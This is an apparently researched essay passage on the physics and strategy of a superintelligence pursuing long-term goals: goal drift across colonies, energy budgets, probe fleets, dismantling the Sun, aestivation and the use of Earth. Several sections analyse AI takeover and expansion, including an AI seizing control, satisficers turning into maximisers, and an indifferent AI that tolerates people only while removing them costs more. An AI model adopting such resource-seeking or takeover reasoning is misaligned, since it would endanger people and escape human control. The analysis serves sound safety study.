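Storing copies far apart protects them from shared disasters but delays checking. Suppose five sites are a thousand light-years apart, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing its data. If checking and repair take 2,000 years, each site has a 0.2% chance of failing in that time. The chance of losing all five at once during a billion years is about one in 60 million. Long delays therefore don't make it much harder to preserve a goal, as long as the sites are reliable and fail independently.

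Agreeing on what the goal requires is harder, because each region has to act before the others can reply. Forethought suggests giving every colony the same procedure for settling differences when they meet. The essay *far coordination* suggests that a colony and its parent could compare themselves periodically, perhaps every million years. According to the essay, this is feasible between stars but much more difficult between galaxies.

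Cosmic expansion eventually makes it impossible. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a new colony and its home galaxy can exchange before expansion separates them for good. If the colony's distance is R and its founders travelled at a fraction v of the speed of light, the number is

n = R_max/R − 1/v,

where R_max is 16.6 billion light-years, the farthest that light leaving today could ever reach, measured by present distances. For a galaxy six million light-years away, n is about 2,770, counting messages in both directions. For a supercluster 230 million light-years away, it is about 70. If a civilisation spreads at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies can never send even one message home. A more powerful transmitter wouldn't change this, because the limit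 comes from the speed of light.

A colony whose goals had drifted could also become a danger to the others. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines among the threats that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. Distance would delay this threat but not remove it. Expansion could continue despite a lot of drift. Olson notes that it continues as long as each colony finds some reason to settle the next galaxy, even one unrelated to the original goal.

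## Which long-term goals would be physically expensive?

Storing a goal for a billion years takes a trivial share of a star's energy output, so a superintelligence could use nearly all its resources to pursue the goal. How much it could achieve with them depends on the goal.

### Six goals and what they run short of

Every goal has a limiting resource that runs out first, which may be bit erasure, speed, memory, matter, transport or continuing repair. The table gives examples for an agent that can use the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this kind "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", so the figures show orders of magnitude and don't predict what anyone could build soon.

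| Goal | Limiting resource | Rough size | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed archive of 10²⁴ bits | Memory, then repair | 20 grams of diamond per copy | Calculation for a design nobody has built |
| Find proofs by trying every candidate | Erased bits | 10⁶³ candidates in a billion years | Calculation |
| Run as many simulated minds as possible | Erased bits | 10²² to 10³³ minds at once | Calculation from disputed estimates |
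| Fill space with paperclips | Matter | 10²⁶ paperclips from half of Mercury | Calculation |
| Send probes to other galaxies | Transport | 10³⁰ joules | Engineering estimate |
| Hold territory against rivals | Speed and continuing repair | Whatever the rivals can spend | Guess |

The archive needs by far the least. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a diamond that stores one bit per atom, with carbon-12 for one value and carbon-13 for the other. It would hold 5×10²² bits per gram, so 20 grams could store about 400 times all the data in the human world, by the estimate they cite.

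Proving theorems by blind search would exhaust any energy supply. The Sun's output over a billion years could erase about 4×10⁶³ bits. If checking each candidate proof erased only one bit, that energy would be enough to try every proof up to 211 bits long, or about 26 letters. A million times as much energy would extend the maximum length by only 20 bits. A theorem-prover would therefore gain much more from better methods than from more energy, although it could always use more energy. Reversible computing would avoid most of the erasure, but hardware and time would then limit the search.

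The figure for simulated minds spans eleven orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much computation a mind needs. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) recalls once using 10²² to 10²⁵ to be on the safe side. He warns that calculating energy use from an assumed number of operations "will give you any answer you want". The table assumes that each operation erases one bit. If each mind instead used 20 watts, as a real brain does, the Sun's output could power 2×10²⁵ minds.

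An agent that wants paperclips would run out of material before it ran out of energy. Taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into paperclips would use about four hours of the Sun's output, if making them took 20 million joules per kilogram, roughly what steelmaking takes now.

The power needed to hold territory depends on the threat. One-watt sentries in 762 million galaxies, one per galaxy, would together use less power than the New Carlisle data centre. But a defender facing a rival that controls a star might have to match the star's power output, react quickly, and keep its defences in repair for as long as the rival exists.

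### Six hours of sunlight

In their main calculation, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could launch probes to every galaxy in the reachable universe with the energy from a few hours of sunlight. The reachable universe is the matter that probes launched today could reach before cosmic expansion carries it away.

1. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. They assume a mass of 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighing one gram can build an oak.
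2. The probe travels at 80% of the speed of light and has to brake when it arrives. The starting mass is m₀ = m₁ exp[artanh(v/c)/s], where m₁ is the replicator's mass, v the speed, c the speed of light, and s the rocket's exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For a fusion rocket they take s as 0.0843, which makes m₀ about 14 tonnes. They round this up to 15.
3. A fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun, provides the initial speed, so the probe carries no fuel for that. Its kinetic energy is 9×10²⁰ joules, about a year and a half of humanity's energy supply.
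4. At that speed, probes can reach 762 million galaxies. Two for each galaxy makes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37×10³⁰ joules.
5. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power, and the launcher turns half of that into motion. Together they deliver 6.3×10²⁵ watts, so the launches take 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

Other designs change the speed, the mass and the number of galaxies within reach.

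| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies reached | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
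| No rocket | 99% | 1 kilogram | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last design relies on cosmic expansion to slow the probe relative to its target, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The 500-tonne replicator comes from a deliberately conservative 1980 design. Even with that replicator, the slowest set of launches would take only about two millionths of the Sun's remaining life.

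The swarm must first be built. Armstrong and Sandberg propose making it from Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power machines that mine material and turn it into more collectors, which power more mining. If new collectors take five years to build and place, and a tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. This requires complete automation. The exact efficiencies matter little because exponential growth soon makes up for a poor start.

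Dust is a much more serious weakness. At these speeds, a grain weighing a hundred-millionth of a gram can destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. To fit that cross-section, a 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long. With a cross-section of one square metre, the exponent would be ten thousand times larger, and practically no unshielded probe would reach the farthest galaxies.

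A real fleet would need shielding from dust. "Eternity in Six Hours" mentions a light shield flying ahead of the probe, with a magnetic field to deflect the debris, but leaves it out of the estimate. The paper also says that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies, and that the probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way's dust. The launch energy is proportional to the mass of the probes. If the total were a million times too low, the launches would take about 700 years of the Sun's output. A mistake about dust or shielding could make the plan impossible, because a probe's chance of survival falls exponentially with the number of destructive collisions expected along the way.

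### What one kilogram can compute

The matter an agent has limits how much it can compute, wherever it pursues its goal. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the limits for an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre.

A computer's energy limits its speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the original, where ħ is 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter has 9×10¹⁶ joules, enough for at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't change the total, because each part then runs proportionally slower.

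A computer's maximum entropy, measured in bits, is the most information it can store. To estimate this limit for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, Lloyd supposes that all its mass has turned into radiation. The radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and could store about 2×10³¹ bits. Lloyd compares such a memory to a thermonuclear explosion and doubts that anyone could contain it.

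Ordinary matter is a more realistic material. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations. That is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop, and still 10²³ times the highest of the brain estimates in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*

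Both machines suit work that many parts can do at once. Each bit in the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed the machine, so frequent communication between distant parts would slow the computation greatly. A long chain of steps that each depend on the one before would run better in a smaller machine, but that machine would have less room for memory.

Lloyd's limit on computing speed depends on how much energy a computer contains, not how much it uses up, so an agent that computes reversibly may value matter more as building material than as fuel.

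### Taking the Sun apart

Some writers on superintelligence conclude that it would dismantle the Sun. The Sun has more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and the next nearest star is over four light-years away. The Sun irreversibly uses up its fuel as it shines, whereas an agent that extracted the material could store it or rebuild it into something else later. If several agents were competing, the one with the most machines would also have an advantage.

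A project to pull the Sun apart could power itself by fusing some of the Sun's material. Overcoming the Sun's gravity would take about 3×10⁴¹ joules beyond the heat already in the Sun, which is as much energy as it radiates in 25 million years. But fusing one kilogram of its material releases enough energy to lift roughly 3,000 kilograms out of it.

Doing it quickly would be harder. To finish in 10,000 years, the machinery would have to do work at about 2,500 times the Sun's present power output. If it wasted as much energy as it used for lifting, radiating the waste heat at 300 kelvin would take a sphere nearly three times as wide as Neptune's orbit. Hotter radiators could be much smaller. Nobody has a detailed design for any of this, so the energy balance shows only that gravity doesn't make it impossible.

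The Sun is also poor building material, since more than 98% of it is hydrogen and helium. The rest has about ten times the mass of all the planets combined. The output of reversible computers grows as the square root of the product of power and hardware, so an agent that had already used the planets could roughly triple its computing by adding that material, at the same total power. An agent that wanted iron objects could use the hydrogen too, because fusing hydrogen all the way to iron releases energy.

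The Sun's matter is useful for physical reasons, but an agent would also need a motive to take the Sun apart. An agent with a modest computing job could finish it with a small swarm of solar collectors. Only an agent that keeps gaining from more computing, or that fears somebody else will get the matter first, has a reason to dismantle the Sun.

### Goals that end and goals that don't

An AI whose goal is to prove one particular theorem can finish, but one whose goal is to find as many primes as possible never can, because there are infinitely many.

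The second AI has a use for every joule it can get, however much energy each prime takes to find. If each prime takes c joules, the AI can find R/c primes with R joules. Doubling c halves that number, but more energy still lets it find more primes.

If the energy needed per prime, c, doubles, the AI still wants more energy, but how the value of the next joule changes depends on how quickly the AI's returns diminish. If every prime counts equally, the next joule is worth half as much as before, because it yields half as much of a prime. If returns diminish steeply, so that the value of having n primes is −1/n, then the value of R joules is −c/R and the next joule is worth c/R². Doubling c then makes the next joule worth twice as much, because the AI has fewer primes and values another one more.

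Energy and error-correction requirements matter more to an agent with several goals, because it might give up a goal that requires a lot of either for one that requires less. Switching goals changes what the agent builds, but it reduces the resources the agent takes only if the less demanding goal can be completed.

Impatience wouldn't reliably stop an agent from launching probes either. An agent may care very little now about what a probe will achieve in a hundred million years. But if it discounts everything in the future at the same rate, it also cares very little about the energy needed to launch the probe just before then, so it would still expect to launch it when the time comes.

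### Why an agent with enough might still expand

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that the value they get from resources levels off. In its main example, the value of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This can never exceed 1, and $394 provides 98% of that maximum. Such an AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

But the same AI would choose a 99% chance of controlling the universe over a guaranteed $394, because 0.99 is more than 0.98. A larger payment would help, though no payment would be enough if the AI were more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought acknowledges this and intends the method for earlier, weaker systems. A levelling-off value restrains an agent least when that agent is a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

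Forethought also considers whether fear of catastrophe would lead such an AI to seize control. It argues that the AI would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one, so it would usually prefer a likely payment to a less likely takeover. The argument is weaker if an enemy could keep destroying what the AI values, because extra resources could then decide who wins and so might be worth a great deal.

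An agent with a bounded goal can also keep trying to make success more certain, like the AI that keeps checking that its car is red. If an agent wants one object to survive, and each independent copy has a 10% chance of failing, a twenty-first copy raises the chance that at least one survives by only about 10⁻²⁰, but an agent that wants nothing else has no better use for the material.

One proposed remedy is a satisficer, an agent that stops looking once it has a plan that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that this is unreliable if the agent can change its own program. For example, a satisficer might accept any plan expected to yield at least nine paperclips. A simple way to meet that threshold may be to turn itself into a maximiser, which always chooses the plan with the highest expected yield.

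A commenter on the essay gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse them and take ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would take the ten and expect an average of nine, which meets her target.

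Other commenters reply that Sally wouldn't need to change if she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, and that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition. So a satisficer wouldn't inevitably become a maximiser, but it has no particular reason to avoid becoming one, and it might also build a maximising helper and neglect to switch it off. The original design would also be satisfied by a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the average is ten. An agent that cares only about the first nine paperclips would reject that gamble, but would keep trying to make the nine more certain.

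Safety gives an agent further reasons to spread. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation around a few stars is vulnerable to a nearby supernova, and one confined to a single galaxy is vulnerable to war. They add that a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might still fill them with "police probes" to stop breakaway groups from escaping or rivals from gathering resources there. Because launches take so few resources, they argue that going first is safer.

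These are guesses about strategy, and the safest choice could be the opposite one, because a colony whose goals drift can become a danger to its founders. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reduces that risk by sending probes straight to their targets, which leaves as few as two steps between the founders and their last colony. An agent that wanted certainty would have to compare the danger of remaining alone in one place with the danger from its own probes, and the energy needed to launch them would hardly affect the decision.

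### What the costs discourage

High energy requirements mainly affect how an agent pursues a goal. A fusion rocket that had to brake from 99% of the speed of light instead of 80% would need to weigh over a billion tonnes to deliver the same 30 grams. Launching one would take about three hours of the swarm's power, and launching the 165 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs at that speed would take 58 million years. A fission rocket doing the same job would outweigh all the planets combined. An agent in a hurry would have to develop antimatter rockets or find a way to brake without fuel.

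A superintelligence would also have reason to avoid erasing bits needlessly, because erasure produces heat. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. If each operation erased one bit, and the computer were the size of Jupiter with no extra radiators, its surface would have to reach about 1,400 kelvin to radiate the heat, which is hot enough to melt silver. Reversible operations would avoid most of that heat, especially if the machine ran no faster than its work required.

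Correcting errors makes very hot, dense computing even more energy-intensive. To stay reliable, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a hypothetical one-kilogram computer, has to radiate its errors away through a surface of about a hundredth of a square metre. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

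## Would a patient superintelligence wait for a colder universe?

A superintelligence might get more computation from its energy by waiting. The sky, now at about 2.7 kelvin, cools as the universe expands, so a machine that radiates its heat into space could erase more bits per joule in the far future. The case for waiting depends on whether the machine has anywhere else to put its entropy.

### Dyson's hibernation

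In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could last forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a mind is a pattern that could run on any material, and that halving its temperature would halve its speed without otherwise changing its experience. Its power use would then fall as the square of its temperature, because at half the temperature it would have half as many thoughts per second and each would take half as much energy.

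A mind that kept cooling would eventually produce heat faster than it could get rid of it. As its temperature T fell, the most heat that a fixed amount of matter could radiate would fall as T³, faster than the heat the mind produced. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate. It would be awake for a fraction of the time that shrank in proportion to T, and would keep radiating heat while it slept.

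Averaged over waking and sleeping, thinking per year then falls as T² and energy use per year as T³. Suppose T falls as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe. Total thinking is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if p is more than 1/3, so any value in between allows infinite thinking on finite energy. With p = 3/8, each time the universe's age grows 256-fold, the mind uses half of its remaining energy and at least quadruples the thinking it has done so far. By Dyson's figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6×10³⁰ joules to keep going forever, which the Sun radiates in under five hours.

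Astronomers later found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that Dyson's plan can't work in such a universe. Every observer is surrounded by a horizon that no signal can cross from outside, and faint radiation at a constant temperature fills the space inside. A mind can't get colder than that radiation without a refrigerator, which also needs energy. Each thought therefore takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

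Krauss and Starkman also raise objections that apply to any expanding universe. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, the clock needs power, and a clock made from a finite number of parts will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. Reversible computing doesn't help indefinitely, because a machine with a finite memory has to erase something to store anything new. Without erasing, it could only reshuffle the same data. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson defended the core of his argument by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, but his scheme still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

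Krauss and Starkman expect these limits to matter only after more than 10⁵⁰ years. Long before then, a superintelligence would face the more practical problem of getting the most computation out of a finite supply of energy.

### The case for sleeping

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest aestivation, which means storing resources and staying inactive until the universe is colder. They offer it as a reason nobody has seen aliens, but the argument applies to any agent that wants as much computation as possible.

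1. Even a computer that is almost entirely reversible has to erase some bits, to correct errors and to create blank memory.
2. Each erasure takes at least kT ln 2, and the lowest T freely available is the temperature of the sky.
3. The background radiation cools exponentially until it is fainter than the constant radiation from the horizon, which has a temperature of 2.67×10⁻³⁰ kelvin. This takes about 1.4 trillion years.
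4. The sky will then be about 10³⁰ times colder than it is today, so a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits.

On these figures, converting Earth's mass into energy at that time would power about a hundred times as much computation as converting the whole observable universe today. The agent also has a reason to wake up, because the sky eventually reaches a final temperature. If the sky kept cooling forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the agent would never compute anything.

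A working machine would gain less than a factor of 10³⁰ by waiting, because its own heat keeps it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a sphere with a radius of 163 million light-years and uses the matter of a supercluster of galaxies as fuel. The slower the machine runs, the colder it can be. The gains below are calculated from the temperatures they give.

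| Plan | Operating temperature | Erasures per joule, compared with a machine at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the fuel within 10³³ years, in case protons decay | 7.6×10⁻⁶ K | 360,000 times |
| Cool until quantum tunnelling limits the memory more than heat does | 10⁻⁸ K | 270 million times |
| Run close to the final temperature | Near 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10³⁰ times |

Under the last plan, the civilisation would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit. The paper calls the middle plan more realistic. The sky will be cold enough for it within a few hundred billion years, and the gain would still be a factor of 270 million.

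A superintelligence that slept until the universe cooled could let the stars burn and waste little energy, provided it could later convert ordinary matter almost completely into energy, perhaps with the help of black holes. A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. But if the superintelligence could get energy only by fusing hydrogen, the stars would burn most of its fuel while it slept.

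### What a sleeper has to assume

The plan also depends on what the agent values and how safe it is. Three of its assumptions matter most for a superintelligence.

- The agent hardly discounts the future. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is a growth rate of about 5×10⁻¹¹ per year. An agent that discounts faster than that, or about one part in 20 billion per year, would do better to compute now.
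- Its parts stay coordinated. If one faction wakes early and starts using the common store, the others lose what they were saving.
- It can defend its territory while it sleeps, both against other advanced civilisations and against new ones that arise inside it.

Sandberg and colleagues respond to the worry about discounting by arguing that a sleeping mind doesn't experience the delay, so it might discount only the time it spends awake. But the sleeper could still lose its whole store while it waits. If the chance of that is more than one in 20 billion per year, it loses more by waiting, on average, than it gains. The one-in-a-million yearly risk of a common disaster from the earlier discussion of backup copies would be 20,000 times too high.

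*That is not dead which can eternal lie* finds coordination and defence hard to judge. Defenders would have large local stockpiles, while attackers would have to bring everything with them. A defender could also threaten to destroy its own resources, which would leave an invader with nothing to gain. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, with the same title, objects that civilisations that use matter and energy to grow would soon outnumber those that sleep. This is a small problem for a superintelligence with no rivals, at least until its own colonies diverge enough to become rivals.

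Even an agent that satisfies all three assumptions may have little use for the extra computation. An AI that searches for primes would benefit in full, since more erasures would let it find more primes. But for an AI that looks for proofs by trying every candidate, 10³⁰ times as many erasures would add only about 100 bits, or 12 letters, to the longest proof it could reach. An AI that guards a painting can't sleep until the universe is colder, because the painting would be unguarded in the meantime.

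### Why computing now may waste nothing

Bennett and colleagues accept the Landauer limit but deny that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the cosmic background radiation. The universe today is full of stars, gas clouds and other objects at different temperatures, and an agent can use their negentropy to erase bits instead. Each erased bit uses up one bit of negentropy, however warm the background is.

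An engine can use up the negentropy in the insulated box of hot and cold water described earlier to erase about 3.8×10²⁴ bits. The box still has all its energy afterward, so its owner can keep the warm water and use it when the sky is colder. The water now contains 3.8×10²⁴ more bits of entropy, so it can erase 3.8×10²⁴ fewer bits later. The argument for sleeping wrongly implies that the reduction is 10³⁰ times as large.

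Radiating heat into the sky now wastes the future gain. A joule released at 2.7 kelvin erases about 4×10²² bits, while the same joule could erase roughly 4×10⁵² bits if saved for the cold era. An agent saving for that era can therefore keep computing, as long as it is careful about where it puts its entropy.

To find out where the original argument went wrong, Bennett and colleagues built a simple model that reproduces its conclusion. The model requires a very unusual store of energy, one that can do a great deal of work but can't absorb any appreciable entropy. An agent with only such stores has to release the entropy from every erased bit into the sky, so it benefits from waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly, although they caution that he and his co-authors did not endorse the model.

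They also correct the original paper's claim that cooling a machine below its surroundings always wastes energy. In principle it needn't, because a battery can power a heat pump that makes one object colder and another warmer, and an engine running between the two can later recharge the battery. So the lower error rates of cold hardware are a reason to refrigerate a computer, but not necessarily a reason to wait for a colder universe.

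According to Bennett and colleagues, an agent has reason to postpone erasures only once it controls all the matter it can reach well enough to prevent wasteful heat loss, and has used up every difference within that matter, leaving it all in equilibrium.

### Greedy and patient strategies

Once both conditions hold, the only remaining source of work is the difference between the agent's warm matter and the cooling sky. Suppose the matter has a constant heat capacity C (the heat it gives up per kelvin of cooling) and a temperature T_R, while the sky is at T. Cooling the matter to T releases C(T_R − T) of heat and removes C ln(T_R/T) of entropy. The sky has to absorb that entropy, which takes TC ln(T_R/T) of the heat, and an ideal engine turns the rest into work. Dividing the work by kT ln 2 gives the number of bits that the agent can erase:

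N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

Suppose the matter and the sky start at the same temperature, and the sky then cools to a hundredth of that temperature. A patient agent waits until the cooling ends and runs its engine once, with T_R/T equal to 100, so the second bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4. A greedy agent runs its engine repeatedly as the sky cools, each time until its matter is as cold as the sky.

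| Times the agent runs its engine (after equal percentage drops in the sky's temperature) | Total bits erased, in units of C / k ln 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 (patient) | 94.4 |
| 2 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| Continuously (greedy) | 0 |

The greedy agent does badly because heat that flows across a small temperature difference does very little work. If the sky cools by a small amount ΔT between runs, each run erases only about ½(ΔT/T)² in the table's units. Halving ΔT doubles the number of runs but quarters the amount each run erases, so the total roughly halves. The patient agent's total grows almost in proportion to T_R/T when the ratio is large, as the original argument predicted.

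Even at this stage, the agent might not have to wait. It could build a large insulated container around some of the background radiation and run an engine between its warm matter and the colder radiation inside. Entropy put into the container stays under the agent's control, so the process is reversible and doesn't reduce what the agent can do later. The agent could repeat this until it ran out of matter for containers, and would have to wait only after that.

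These arguments assume the sky is an infinite heat bath whose temperature falls. In reality the radiation also thins out, which slows the exchange of heat, and no insulation is perfect. Bennett and colleagues say that a more realistic model might invalidate both the original argument and their reply, and that it is unclear whether waiting would help even in the one case where their model predicts a benefit.

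### Colder places that exist already

Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to compute at low temperatures without waiting for the universe to cool. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) considers how astronomers could detect very cold computers around other stars. Garrett cites the rebuttal and adds that even a sleeping civilisation needs machinery to monitor, maintain and compute in the meantime. An agent could reach lower temperatures by moving away from its star. An object heated only by sunlight settles at about 28 kelvin at 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun, and at 12 kelvin at 550 times that distance. Within the Milky Way's disc, starlight keeps the practical minimum at 3.5 to 4 kelvin. At that temperature, a machine could erase about 80 times as many bits per joule as at room temperature, but it would need far larger radiators.

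Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, names black holes as one of the few places where an agent could get rid of heat more efficiently than in today's sky. A black hole with the mass of a billion Suns should have a temperature of about 6×10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, far below the sky's 2.7 kelvin. A machine nearly as cold as the black hole would lose heat to it extremely slowly, so a useful machine would have to be warmer. The black hole could absorb roughly 60 gigawatts from a machine at a hundredth of a kelvin, and each joule would erase about 270 times as many bits as it could at 2.7 kelvin. This is only a calculation. Nobody has designed such a machine, and it would need nearly perfect insulation from the rest of the sky.

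*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have attacked aestivation for its opportunity costs as well as its thermodynamics. It also argues that a civilisation devoted to computing could do most of its work in one efficient place and still send other stars probes and archives that need few resources.

### Would a sleeper leave others alone?

In the original argument, a patient superintelligence expands before it sleeps, so spending the next trillion years asleep would not make it harmless. Launching the probes would take little energy, an estimated six hours of sunlight. An agent that wants the matter in galaxies outside our local supercluster also has to claim it early, because those galaxies will be out of reach long before the sky gets close to its final temperature. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, the expansion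 of the universe will have stretched the light from everything outside the supercluster by a factor of more than 5,000.

A patient superintelligence might also gather distant matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation could increase the mass of its supercluster up to 2,700-fold by moving material in from farther away, although it would end up with less than a tenth of all the mass it could reach. If it couldn't use thin gas and dark matter as fuel for the journey, the gain would be about a hundred times smaller. In the forum post *Hidden universal expansion*, one of them concedes that even sleeping civilisations should have automatic systems that gather gas and keep stars from drifting out of galaxies.

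Sandberg and colleagues also expect a sleeping civilisation to leave autonomous machines to stop invaders and young civilisations from reducing the value of its territory, for example by banning self-replicating probes. They add that the sleeping civilisation might find it worthwhile to ignore small new civilisations, or to prevent any from appearing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with Sandberg, warns that breaking such a civilisation's rules "might be our last action as a species".

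People could still do fairly well under such a sleeper. It has no urgent use for Earth or its sunlight, and a billion years of human life would use a negligible part of its store. A commenter on *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that a first coloniser with steeply diminishing returns might let latecomers have a billion star systems for a billion years. But that coloniser places some value on other civilisations or hopes to gain from trading with them. An indifferent AI would tolerate people only as long as removing them was more trouble than watching them. It would have a strong reason to stop them from building a second superintelligence, which could take its store while it slept, and it would want Earth's matter when it woke.

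If Bennett and colleagues are right, people wouldn't even get that delay. An agent could use matter immediately without sacrificing anything later, so it would have no reason to leave any idle. They describe the cooling sky as an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter with no useful energy left, because the agent could still build containers from it. Delay is also wasteful, since every star that shines freely sends entropy into a sky that is still warm. Earth does the same on a much smaller scale by radiating heat into space.

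They end by hoping that such a civilisation would keep a few stars as public art, since this would use only a small fraction of its resources. Their thermodynamic argument gives the civilisation no reason to do this, so it would have to value the stars for their appearance.

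## Why would it use Earth when space holds far more?

An agent with no reason to wait for a colder universe can start building at once and has to choose where. Nearly all the energy and matter it could reach is beyond Earth, so several writers expect AI to lose interest in the planet.

### The case for going elsewhere

In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that space "offers many more resources than our thin film of biosphere" and suits properly designed robots. He expects some AIs to stay fascinated by life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and beyond. In a talk published by organism.earth, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he likewise says that AIs will go where most of the physical resources are. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts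 that humans and AIs now compete for land but thinks this will pass because AIs will find much better energy in space.

Estimates of the available energy support the case for using space. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy humanity captures about 3,000-fold, and that collectors in space could raise it a billionfold more. A panel in space also avoids night and clouds, so each square metre receives about seven times as much sunlight as it would on the ground, on average. SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

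Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, call heat "an enemy of computation" because a joule erases fewer bits in warmer surroundings. Starlight warms everything in the Galaxy but is weaker farther from the centre, so they expect advanced civilisations, probably made up of machines by then, to move their computing outwards until matter becomes too scarce. The travellers could go slowly, as compact stored data, and would save more energy through efficient computing than they used on the journey. Such civilisations might leave younger ones alone in case one of them discovers a better design for a computer.

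Earth is also hard to leave. A kilogram on its surface needs at least 63 megajoules to escape Earth's gravity, nearly 500 times as much as it would need to escape from the dwarf planet Ceres.

### How large the advantages are

Space has an overwhelming advantage in energy, but its other advantages are smaller than they look.

Most of the matter outside Earth is hydrogen and helium. Earth has about half of all the rock and metal inside Jupiter's orbit, and its crust alone has more than ten times the mass of the asteroid belt. An agent that wants silicon, iron or aluminium would find few larger deposits nearby.

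A computer just outside the solar system would already get most of the benefit of cold. Moving it out of the Galaxy would cool it only from about 3.5 kelvin to 2.7, which would let each joule erase about a quarter more bits. It would have to bring fuel to either place, because starlight in the Sun's part of the Galaxy delivers only about five microwatts per square metre.

Cooling is also difficult in space. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that a vacuum is a very good insulator, so a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it. The New Carlisle data centre would need a panel of about 1.1 square kilometres there, radiating from both sides at 300 kelvin. On Earth, it could shed the same heat by evaporating about 420 litres of water a second.

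Earth's gravity would hardly slow an agent that could launch things efficiently. The one-kilogram collector assumed earlier for a Dyson swarm generates about 270 watts, so in under three days it would produce the 63 megajoules needed to lift it out of Earth's gravity.

### Taking both

An agent that can build more machines can use many places at once, not only the best one. Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI "can just harvest both" the Sun and Earth, using any site that yields more than it takes to exploit.

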